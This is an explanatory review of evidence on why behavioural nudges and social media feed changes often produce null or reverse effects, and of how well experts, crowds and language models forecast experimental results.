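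The average effect may also be the wrong thing to argue about. Szaszi and colleagues point out that even after a severe correction, the effects of individual nudges would mostly range from 1 SD below the average to 1 SD above it. The statistics blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions at all, and Maier and colleagues accepted in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was an important issue.

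Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the corrections made by Maier's and Szaszi's teams, which relied on models in which true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published effects are positive, so the models work only on the assumption that researchers hid most of the backfires. The same data would also fit a lopsided pattern in which most nudges do almost nothing, some help a lot and few do harm.

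The nudge units' results support the lopsided pattern, because their records include failed trials. About 81% of their estimates were positive, but most were close to zero and a minority were large. DellaVigna and Linos also found that a single bell curve fitted both sets of trials badly.

Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects in the two corrected models average 0.26 and 0.44 SD, and argues that nudging's benefits therefore survive the corrections. This argument is much less persuasive because it leaves out the negative effects. Even if true effects were spread evenly around zero with an SD of 0.5, the positive half would average about 0.4. A government choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether its effect will be positive or negative.

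Even the nudge units' records may be incomplete. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (2024), Maier and colleagues fitted a range of models to the same 241 results. The data favoured models in which some negative results went unreported, by about three to one. They call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They also compared 32 of the federal unit's reports with its published plans. Nearly all the reports gave the planned main outcome, but 14 of the 22 whose plans included robustness checks left them out.

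Later reviews of particular kinds of nudge were similarly discouraging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* combined 89 studies that tried to improve people's health by telling them how others behave. The small average benefit disappeared after correcting for selective publication. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, came to the same conclusion about attempts to reduce emissions without financial incentives.

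### Nudges that moved people the wrong way

DellaVigna and Linos found that 13 of the nudge units' 241 nudges significantly reduced the behaviour they were meant to encourage, while none of the 74 academic nudges did. If no nudge had any effect, chance would produce about six such results (2.5% of 241), so some of the 13 reductions are probably real. In one trial, a website redesigned to attract applicants to a city board had a negative effect. In *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (2025), Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which nudges will help, do nothing or backfire.

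Three well-known cases suggest different ways in which this can happen, though the evidence for them is not equally strong.

Schultz and colleagues (2007) left notes on the doors of about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89. The researchers thought that frugal households had treated the average as a standard to move towards.

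The researchers had also randomly chosen some households to receive a drawn face with the comparison, smiling if the household used less than average and frowning if it used more. Frugal households that got a smiling face did not significantly increase their use. Every household received the comparison, so there was no randomly assigned group without it to show whether the comparison caused the increase among the other frugal households. Some households with unusually low readings would have drifted back up anyway. But because the faces were assigned randomly, that drift should have affected frugal households with and without a smiling face equally, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

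Beshears and colleagues (2015) worked with a manufacturing company that sent simplified pension forms to employees who were saving little or nothing. Some forms, chosen at random, also stated how many colleagues of a similar age were already saving. Among unionised employees who had not joined the plan and were not eligible for automatic enrolment, this information lowered the share who signed up from about 10% to about 6%.

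The researchers suggest that the comparison discouraged people by making them feel far behind. In support of this, the reaction was concentrated among employees who earned less than their colleagues, and employees saved less when they were shown higher saving rates among their colleagues. The experiment was randomized, but the comparison reduced saving in only one of the groups studied, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

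Texas displayed the year's number of road deaths on electronic highway signs to make drivers more careful, but only during one week each month. Hall and Madsen used this schedule as a natural experiment in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022), comparing crashes near the signs in campaign weeks with crashes in other weeks. In campaign weeks, there were 1.52% more crashes over the 5 kilometres after a sign and 1.35% more over 10 kilometres.

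Signs showed the death count for only part of a campaign week. Hall and Madsen estimate that displaying it raised crashes over 10 kilometres by 4.5%, about as much as raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. The calculation resembles the one for a complier effect. Dividing the 1.35% increase in crashes during campaign weeks by 4.5% implies that signs were about 30 percentage points more likely to show the count in those weeks.

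Hall and Madsen think that the messages distracted drivers when they needed to concentrate. The effect was larger when the number of deaths on the sign was higher, which fits this explanation. Nobody randomly assigned the weeks, so something else about them could have contributed. But other dangers in those weeks would not explain why the increase depended on the number displayed and faded with distance from the sign.

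### Early sites can overstate later effects

The company Opower created reports that utilities could mail to customers, comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and giving frugal households a message of approval. In a study of about 600,000 households, Hunt Allcott found that the reports cut electricity use by about 2% on average. Even the most frugal tenth of households did not increase their use. The increase seen among frugal households in San Marcos therefore did not recur when utilities sent reports with a message of approval to a much larger population.

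However, savings at later sites were smaller than predicted from the early ones. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Allcott analysed 111 randomized trials of the reports, covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The predictions were too high by roughly half a percentage point, a large error for a programme whose average saving was between 1% and 2%.

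This happened because the early sites were unusual, not because of selective publication or small samples. Each trial gave a sound estimate for its own site. But utilities in more environmentally minded areas adopted the reports sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save, and later extended the programme to others. Adjusting for the household characteristics in the data did not remove the problem. If the first ten organisations to run a trial volunteered because they expected success, ten successful trials are weaker evidence about the hundredth site than they appear.

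### Prompts on Facebook and Twitter

Trials on social media platforms can include enough people to measure very small effects. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports randomized trials of paid ads that reminded people to think about accuracy, without mentioning any particular claim. The trials covered 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users.

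Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the advertisement reduced the chance of sharing any in the following hour by 2.6% in relative terms. If 100 in every 10,000 of these users would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, the advertisement would have stopped two or three of them. At that rate, a trial would need about 2.3 million people in each group to detect the effect reliably. The Twitter users received three advertisements a day for more than a week, with similar results.

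In 20 earlier survey experiments, accuracy prompts reduced people's stated intention to share false headlines by 10%, about four times the reduction on Facebook. The two figures measure different things, but the Facebook figure matters more to a platform deciding whether to use such prompts. Lin and colleagues consider the smaller Facebook effect normal for digital advertising. A reminder that works on any topic can also reduce sharing of false stories that fact-checkers have not yet seen.

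Twitter also tested a prompt that invited users to reconsider before posting a reply that its software had flagged as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports the randomized trial. For every 100 prompts, users deleted 9 tweets, revised 22 and sent 69 unchanged. But users who could receive prompts posted only 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. The share of tweets deleted or revised overstates the prompt's immediate effect because a revised tweet can be just as offensive as the original, and some people would have thought better of a tweet without being asked. People who had seen a prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, which is included in the 6% but not in the counts of deletions and revisions.

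## Why do good intentions produce null or reverse effects?

Many interventions, like Twitter's prompt to reconsider offensive replies, lose much of their effect between the design change and the intended outcome. A feed intervention has to change what people see, through that what they notice or believe, and through that what they do. If enough people behave differently, publishers, companies and other users respond, which changes the environment too.

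If each step is roughly proportional to the one before, the effects multiply:

effect on behaviour = change in exposure × effect of exposure on belief × effect of belief on behaviour

If one link in the causal chain between an intervention and its outcome has almost no effect, the overall effect will be near zero, however strong the other links are. A reverse effect requires a link that works in the wrong direction, such as a warning that makes people want the thing it warns against. That may be one reason null results are more common than reverse effects.

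*Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail* (Osman, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) presents causal diagrams for the eight types of failure that the Queen Mary team identified. One example is a simplified model of organ donation with illustrative numbers. In the model, switching from opt-in to opt-out raises the share of people registered as donors from 20% to 60%, but raises donations only from 14% to 16%. Families veto more donations under opt-out because registration is no longer strong evidence of what their relative wanted.

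### Dilution

A change can be large relative to a feed but small relative to everything a person hears about politics. Nyhan and colleagues offer this as the first explanation for their null results, and their data can be used to estimate how much it matters.

Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook cut their share of the feed by 17.5 percentage points, or about 47 of the 267 posts a day that the control group saw. But political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. Even if no post was both, that is 13.6% of the feed, or about 36 posts a day. If the like-minded share of those posts also fell by 17.5 points, only about 6 political or news posts a day shifted from like-minded sources to other sources.

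Two further numbers are needed, and both are assumptions. Suppose that Facebook supplies a fifth of a person's political information, and that replacing like-minded sources with others in all of that information would lower polarization by 0.5 SD in three months. That would be an enormous effect, equal to about 24 years of the long-term growth in affective polarization. The expected effect of the experiment is then

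0.175 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.0175 SD

This is slightly less than the 0.019 SD that the experiment could reliably detect among its participants, and far less than the 0.12 SD it could rule out for Facebook users in general. The next table shows how the answer changes with the two assumptions.

| Facebook's share of political information | Expected effect if replacing everything is worth 0.2 SD | Expected effect if replacing everything is worth 0.5 SD |
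|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 SD | 0.009 SD |
| 20% | 0.007 SD | 0.018 SD |
| 40% | 0.014 SD | 0.035 SD |

The calculation also assumes that every item of political information counts equally, that effects grow in proportion to exposure, and that people do not replace what they lose. It excludes nonpolitical posts, so the true effect could be larger if those also affect polarization. The shares of political content and news date from 2020, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes many later changes that made both less prominent.

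The deactivation experiment provides a rough check. People who stayed off Facebook lost nearly three times as many like-minded posts as people whose feeds demoted such posts, yet Allcott and colleagues estimated that affective polarization fell by only 0.031 SD, which was not significant after adjustment. That result is consistent with dilution, but equally consistent with political information of any kind rarely changing minds late in a presidential campaign.

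If dilution is the explanation, people who get more of their politics from Facebook should react more. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how much political or like-minded content people had seen there beforehand. This is only weak evidence against dilution, because subgroup estimates are less precise and heavy Facebook users may also get a lot of politics elsewhere. A better test would record everything participants read and watch, and randomly assign them to several strengths of demotion.

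Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on X, where feeds are more political. But they also targeted hostile posts, so we can't isolate the effect of dilution from their result.

### Substitution and compensation

People may look elsewhere for what an intervention removes. The strongest evidence comes from Parler, a social network associated with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February.

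*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their devices. It compared 344 active Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Parler users.

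| Chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe networks together | No significant change | No significant change |

Nobody randomly assigned people to lose Parler, so the result depends on the assumption that the two groups' activity would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their activity moved in parallel during December, which makes that assumption credible. The study directly measured where people went, so it tests substitution, though in an exceptional period.

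The 2020 US election experiments found limited switching to other apps. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or about five extra minutes a day on the two combined. Removing reshares caused no significant migration. Matthew Gentzkow told Nieman Lab that when people left Facebook altogether, other social and news apps took up only about a quarter of the time they saved.

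Substitution is also an unlikely explanation for the null results on like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 0.07 SD in participants' reported use of like-minded media outside Facebook. On Facebook itself, participants engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, but their total clicks and likes on such posts still fell by 0.24 SD, and their comments and reshares by 0.12 SD.

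People can compensate more when an intervention involves giving something up. Osman and colleagues cite a study of office thermostats in which lowering the default temperature slightly saved energy, but people overrode the setting when the reduction was large. In another study, calorie information led diners to choose healthier dishes but then add higher-calorie sides and drinks, so recording only the main course would have made the intervention look successful.

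### Reactions to the intervention itself

People sometimes respond to the attempt to influence them as well as to the content of a message. The best-known explanation is the theory of psychological reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* explains that people want autonomy, and when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion or act in a certain way, they try to restore that freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of appeals to Swiss residents to reduce their carbon emissions, says that a threat to a freedom people believe they have produces reactance, which motivates them to reassert the freedom, possibly by doing what the message discouraged.

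Early researchers thought they could only infer reactance from its effects, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. That made the theory hard to test, because any reverse effect could count as evidence for it. Researchers now measure reactance with questionnaires. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomized trial with 4,013 people, participants rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" and reported how angry they felt and how negative their thoughts were.

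*Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people who perceived a greater threat to their freedom also reported more anger, negative thoughts and resistance. This is good evidence that such reactance exists, but not that it often reverses an intervention's effect in the field. *Nudges that fail*, an essay mainly about default rules, concludes that reactance to nudges appears to be rare.

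Other behavior is easily mistaken for reactance, as a Dutch law on organ donation shows. After parliament voted to make everyone a donor by default, a sign-up drive registered almost six times as many refusals as donors, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which describes this as a rebellion. Some people probably were rebelling, but refusals would have risen even if nobody resented the law. People who don't want to donate have to register under an opt-out system, which they don't need to do under an opt-in system, and willing donors no longer have to.

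A second possible reaction is embarrassment, which may explain why Twitter users retweeted slightly worse material after a public correction. Researchers could test this by randomly making some corrections private and asking people how they felt.

People may also treat a message as information about what is normal. If they want to fit in, they should move toward the stated norm, whereas reactance predicts that people who resent the pressure will move away from it. In the San Marcos experiment, heavy and frugal electricity users both moved toward the neighbourhood average, as a desire to fit in would predict. Because the smiling faces were randomly assigned, ordinary drift toward the average is less likely to explain all of the frugal households' increase.

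In the pension experiment, by contrast, the unionised employees moved away from the norm. This result is equally consistent with reactance and with discouragement, which is the researchers' explanation. They did not measure anger, so they could not tell the two apart.

Social comparisons and norms appeared in 40% of the failed interventions that Osman and colleagues collected. They caution that this may be because such messages are cheap and popular.

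### Useful and harmful content in the same posts

A ranking system acts on signals, such as a post's author or whether the post is a reshare. Useful and harmful posts often share these signals, so a change aimed at one also affects the other. The clearest example is the experiment in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, in which untrustworthy content, ordinary political news and participants' knowledge of the news all declined.

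The experiment on like-minded sources used an even less precise signal. The treatment group saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day than the control group but only 1.24 fewer uncivil ones, a ratio of about 41 to 1.

Chronological feeds had mixed effects. Iyer reports that on Facebook they cut uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. The ordinary algorithm had apparently been increasing uncivil content and reducing content from untrustworthy sources, so removing it reversed both effects.

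Leaving a platform removes its benefits along with its harms. People who left Facebook before the 2020 election scored 0.060 SD better on an index of emotional state, according to Iyer, but knew less about recent news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found the same combination during the 2022 French presidential election. When pooled with earlier studies, its results showed that leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 SD.

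These experiments measured both useful and harmful content and show that the two disappear together, but they do not prove that the missing news caused the loss of knowledge. To test that, researchers could remove reshared news from one group's feeds and an equal number of other reshares from another's. The experiment on hiding toxic posts used a similar comparison for mental health.

### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

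In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attributes this reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens:

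- In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so the highest scores tend to include large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Ten comments under a post may indicate a good conversation, while 500 may indicate a fight.
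- In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher alters students' test scores.
- In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure for their own purposes. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Publishers who write angrier headlines because comments improve their ranking are behaving similarly.

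El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when optimising a measure too hard is useless and when it does harm. In their basic model, an item's score on the measure is its value on the goal plus an independent error. If the goal values and the errors both follow a bell curve, choosing items with higher scores keeps helping, though the link between score and goal gradually weakens. If very large errors are common enough, the top scores consist mostly of error, and among those items a higher score goes with a lower value on the goal.

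For errors of that second kind, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of items than

√(1 ÷ ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. A feed that shows someone the best 50 of 1,700 candidate posts selects about 3%, which by this rule requires a correlation of 0.9996. No platform is likely to have a measure of users' welfare that good.

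As long as the errors are independent of the goal, choosing by the measure still does no worse on average than choosing at random. It can do worse if the errors are largest for the worst items. Suppose a platform wants to show posts its users value, but ranks them by comments. Of its 100 posts, 80 are ordinary, with 2 comments each and a value of 2 to the reader. Another 18 are good conversations, with 8 comments each and a value of 6. The last 2 are quarrels, with 12 comments each and a value of −5. Across all posts, the correlation between comments and value is 0.44.

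| Posts shown | Average comments | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Top 20 by comments | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Top 10 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Top 5 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Top 2 | 12.0 | −5.0 |

Comments rise at every step, but value rises at first and then collapses. A team that tested only the change from 100 posts to 20 would conclude that comments were an excellent target.

Evidence from real feeds gives this account some support. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose political tweets that users did not prefer, which is direct evidence of a gap between engagement and what users wanted. They did not vary how strongly the algorithm optimised for engagement, so they could not tell whether more optimisation widened the gap. Facebook's 2018 formula also fits, but the company has published no experiment on it. The decisive test would randomly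 assign users to several weights on comments and ask how much they valued what they saw. If Goodhart's law is at work, their ratings should level off or fall as the weight rises, even while comments keep increasing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually changed its user's preferences, and found that optimising the measure could then harm the true goal. Tests on past data can miss this problem entirely because a fixed set of records doesn't include that feedback.

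Companies can also respond to an intervention. Osman and colleagues cite banks that worked against new default rules on overdrafts, and *Nudges that fail* calls such efforts "counternudges". Experiments on scattered individuals do not capture these responses.

### The causes and their evidence

| Cause | Link that fails | Best supporting study | Did it test the cause? | Measurement that would separate it from rivals |
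|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Exposure to belief | Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | No, it only fits | All of a person's political information, with several randomly assigned strengths of the change |
| Substitution | Intervention to exposure | Parler's shutdown | Yes, but without random assignment | Total exposure across every platform and outlet |
| Compensation | Behaviour to outcome | Office thermostats | Partly; people overrode large reductions | Related behaviour, such as side dishes as well as main courses |
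| Reactance | Exposure to belief or behaviour, with the wrong sign | Pension forms | No, it only fits | Perceived threat to freedom and anger, measured before the behaviour |
| Embarrassment | Exposure to attention | Public corrections on Twitter | No, it only fits | Randomly assigned public and private corrections |
| Message read as a norm | Exposure to belief, with the wrong sign for some people | San Marcos electricity notes | Partly, through the random faces | Beliefs about what others do, and a group that receives no comparison |
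| Bundled content | Intervention to exposure | No reshares on Facebook | Yes for exposure; no for the loss of knowledge | Separate removal of useful and harmful posts |
| Proxy measure | Behaviour to the true goal | Twitter's engagement-based ranking | Partly; it found a gap but did not vary the optimisation | Users' valuations at several randomly assigned weights |
| Responses by publishers and companies | Behaviour to environment | Banks' response to overdraft rules | No, it is an observed case | What publishers and companies do when whole communities get the change |

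## Can anyone predict the result before the experiment is run?

Dilution, substitution and reactance are easier to recognise after an experiment than before it. If anyone could predict the results, platforms and governments could drop the failures without trying them on the public. Experts, crowds and language models often correctly predict which of several interventions will work better. But people tend to overestimate the effects, and researchers have hardly tested whether any forecaster can spot an intervention that will backfire.

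### A good ranking can come with bad numbers

Forecasting a set of interventions involves ranking them, predicting whether each will help or harm, and predicting the size of each effect. Researchers often score forecasts by their correlation with the results. A correlation of 1 means that forecasts and results rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Doubling every forecast or adding 10 points to each doesn't change the correlation, so it mainly tests ranking.

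In this invented example, a forecaster predicts how much five methods will raise vaccination rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment booked in advance | +8 | +2.0 |
| Personal letter | +6 | +0.5 |
| Text reminder | +4 | +1.0 |
| Comparison with neighbours | +3 | −0.5 |
| Leaflet | +2 | 0.0 |

The correlation between the forecasts and the results is 0.83, which most researchers would consider high, and the forecaster picked the best method. But the average forecast was 4.6 points and the average result 0.6, so the forecaster overestimated the effects nearly eightfold. The forecaster also failed to predict that one method would backfire. The average error was 4.0 points. Predicting zero for every method would have reduced it to 0.8, but would have given no basis for choosing among them.

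A health agency that has already decided to use one of the five should listen to this forecaster when choosing among them, but it should not rely on the unadjusted forecasts to decide whether any of them is worth the money. If earlier forecasts had shown that this person exaggerates about fourfold, the agency could divide each forecast by four. The average error would then be 0.55 points, smaller than the error from predicting zero, although the forecast for the comparison with neighbours would still have the wrong sign.

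### Experts and crowds

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how well 15 monetary and non-monetary treatments would motivate people to work at a task. The experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

Averaging forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true effect is 4 and two people predict 2 and 8, their average of 5 is closer than either forecast. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If they predict 6 and 8, their average of 7 is still 3 points too high.

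PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample also forecast the results. DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts were more accurate than these non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the treatments. A platform that only wants to know which of several designs to test first may therefore learn as much from non-experts as from experts.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their studies' results. According to the platform, there were more than 4,700 forecasters. They made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

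The average forecast was again a good guide to the actual effect, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so an organisation may choose badly if it relies on whoever is most certain. Some forecasters did well across many studies, which suggests that past accuracy is a better reason to trust a forecaster than their job title.

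Overestimated effects also lead to badly designed experiments, because researchers use their expectations to decide how many participants they need. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, a team that expects an effect of 0.2 SD needs

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392 people

in each group. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, it needs 6,272. With only 392, the team would probably get a null result and learn little from it.

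*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports more pessimistic results. It compared scientists' predictions with those of simple rules and models, such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists were never consistently better than these, and often did worse. They overestimated how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings would hold up when repeated. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high correlations, since a forecaster can rank methods well and still be less accurate than a prediction of zero effect, as in the vaccination example. Scientists may get some of their optimism from journals, where selective publication makes nudges look more effective than they are.

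### Fifty-four ways to get people to the gym

Ranking interventions is harder when they resemble each other. Milkman and colleagues ran a megastudy, which tests many interventions on the same population at the same time. Teams of scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage 61,293 members of an American fitness chain to exercise more. According to *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Only 8%, or about four programmes, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

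The most successful programme offered tiny rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout. Impartial judges who forecast the results failed to predict which programmes would be most effective.

The contrast with DellaVigna and Pope's experts may be partly due to the choice of treatments. Most people can guess that a larger payment will usually produce more effort than a smaller one, whereas the gym programmes were all fairly cheap digital encouragements. If the true effects differ little, chance also limits how well anyone can appear to rank them. Suppose the programmes' true effects vary with an SD of 0.1 visits a week and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. Someone who knew every true effect would still achieve a correlation of only about

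√(0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.1²)) = 0.71

The programme that did best in the trial may also have done so partly by chance. The judges' failure to predict the results is still a good reason to test many ideas at once when a trial has room for them, because adding a doubtful one takes few extra resources.

### Product tests at technology companies

Technology companies' A/B tests are a large record of implicit forecasts. Teams seldom spend weeks building a change they expect to make the product worse, so almost every test begins with a prediction that the change will help.

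Most of these predictions fail. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Ron Kohavi, who then led Microsoft's experimentation group, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School reported that about a third of experiments at Microsoft had positive results, a third neutral and a third negative. At Google and Bing, only about 10% to 20% were positive.

Harm was apparently much more common in Microsoft's tests than in the American nudge units' tests, where only 13 of 241 nudges significantly backfired. One plausible reason is that engineers have already improved a mature product many times, so there are more ways to make it worse than better, while a letter about an unpaid fine has usually not been refined like this. The companies' figures also depend on which proxy measure each company chose.

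### Developers who expected AI to speed them up

People can confidently predict an effect and be wrong about its direction as well as its size, even when the forecast is about their own work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces METR's summary of the trial.

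The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it lengthened them by 19%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%. People who cannot tell from experience whether a tool has helped them will struggle to improve their forecasts without a controlled comparison.

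This result applies to those tools and those developers. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers its data unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from AI, so the measured speedup is likely too small. METR says, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though the data are very weak evidence of how much.

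TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the later data, estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If those estimates are right, the developers had some idea of where AI would help most.

### Language models and survey experiments

Language models can make forecasts far more cheaply than a panel of experts. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how different Americans would answer after seeing each experiment's materials, and calculated the effects from the simulated answers. These predictions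 had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as human forecasters'.

The model could have scored well through leakage, meaning that the results were already in its training data and it was reproducing them rather than predicting them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so leakage does not explain the result.

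Other work on surveys and psychology experiments broadly agrees. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* cites a project in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, which are differences in an effect between groups or situations. The simulated effects were also often the wrong size. Interactions matter for predicting backfires because many of the known reverse effects, such as the one among Republicans on Twitter, appeared in one group and not in another.

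### Language models and trials outside surveys

Field experiments should be harder to predict than survey experiments, because people may not notice an intervention or keep acting on it.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an automated system on 276 field experiments from leading economics publications. The system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly, but its accuracy varied and was especially low for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78% needs a benchmark, because a forecaster can score well by predicting a positive effect every time. That strategy would have been right for about 81% of the nudge units' estimates.

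The most demanding test so far is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which covers a broad range of economic interventions. Vivalt gave language models without internet access the researchers' registered plans and asked them to forecast the size of each effect, with a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Almost all the studies were randomized, but the paper does not separate field experiments from other trials.

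Vivalt checked for leakage in several ways:

- Each model forecast only papers whose results first became public after the cutoff of its training data.
- Vivalt excluded papers whose results had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press.
- The models had to report any result they remembered. They reported none in the remaining papers, but did recognise some results from papers already excluded.
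- Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the sample. Leaked results should produce suspiciously good forecasts, so this would remove them first. The remaining forecasts still beat a simple benchmark.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026. The table compares its mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, with those of an older model and two simple rules.

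| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero for every effect | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was thus almost 50% lower than the error from predicting zero, a rule that behavioural scientists have often failed to beat. Even a perfect forecaster would miss some results because of chance in the trials. Vivalt corrected for this in the papers that reported enough detail, and Astra's error fell to 0.015 while the error from predicting zero remained at 0.038.

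The newer models' forecasts also exaggerated the differences between results only slightly. When two forecasts differed by 0.10 SD, the results differed by about 0.09 SD on average. The models' 80% ranges contained about 80% of the results, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. The width of a model's range is therefore a useful guide to its likely error, whereas greater confidence among human forecasters was a sign of lower accuracy.

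The results of feed experiments are still largely too hard to predict. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, about twice the 0.027 SD by which the redesigned feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization. The model's errors may be smaller when the true effects are small, but a forecast would need to be very precise to distinguish a benefit that small from no effect. Few of the results or forecasts in Vivalt's sample were negative, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict when a change will backfire.

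The sample also overrepresents studies with detailed plans, and those studies were generally easier to forecast. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans matched a published result closely enough for the main analysis.

### Realistic answers can hide wrong effects

Hewitt and colleagues obtained their forecasts by simulating respondents. One way to check such simulations is to see how closely the simulated people resemble real ones, and they can do very well on that test. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that built simulated people from two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. The simulations matched those individuals' survey answers 85% as well as the individuals matched their own answers two weeks later.

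But an effect is the difference between two sets of answers, so small errors in each set can produce a large error in the effect. Suppose 50% of real people support a policy without seeing a message and 52% support it after seeing one. A simulation that gives 48% and 55% is within 3 points on both figures, but it estimates the effect at 7 points instead of 2.

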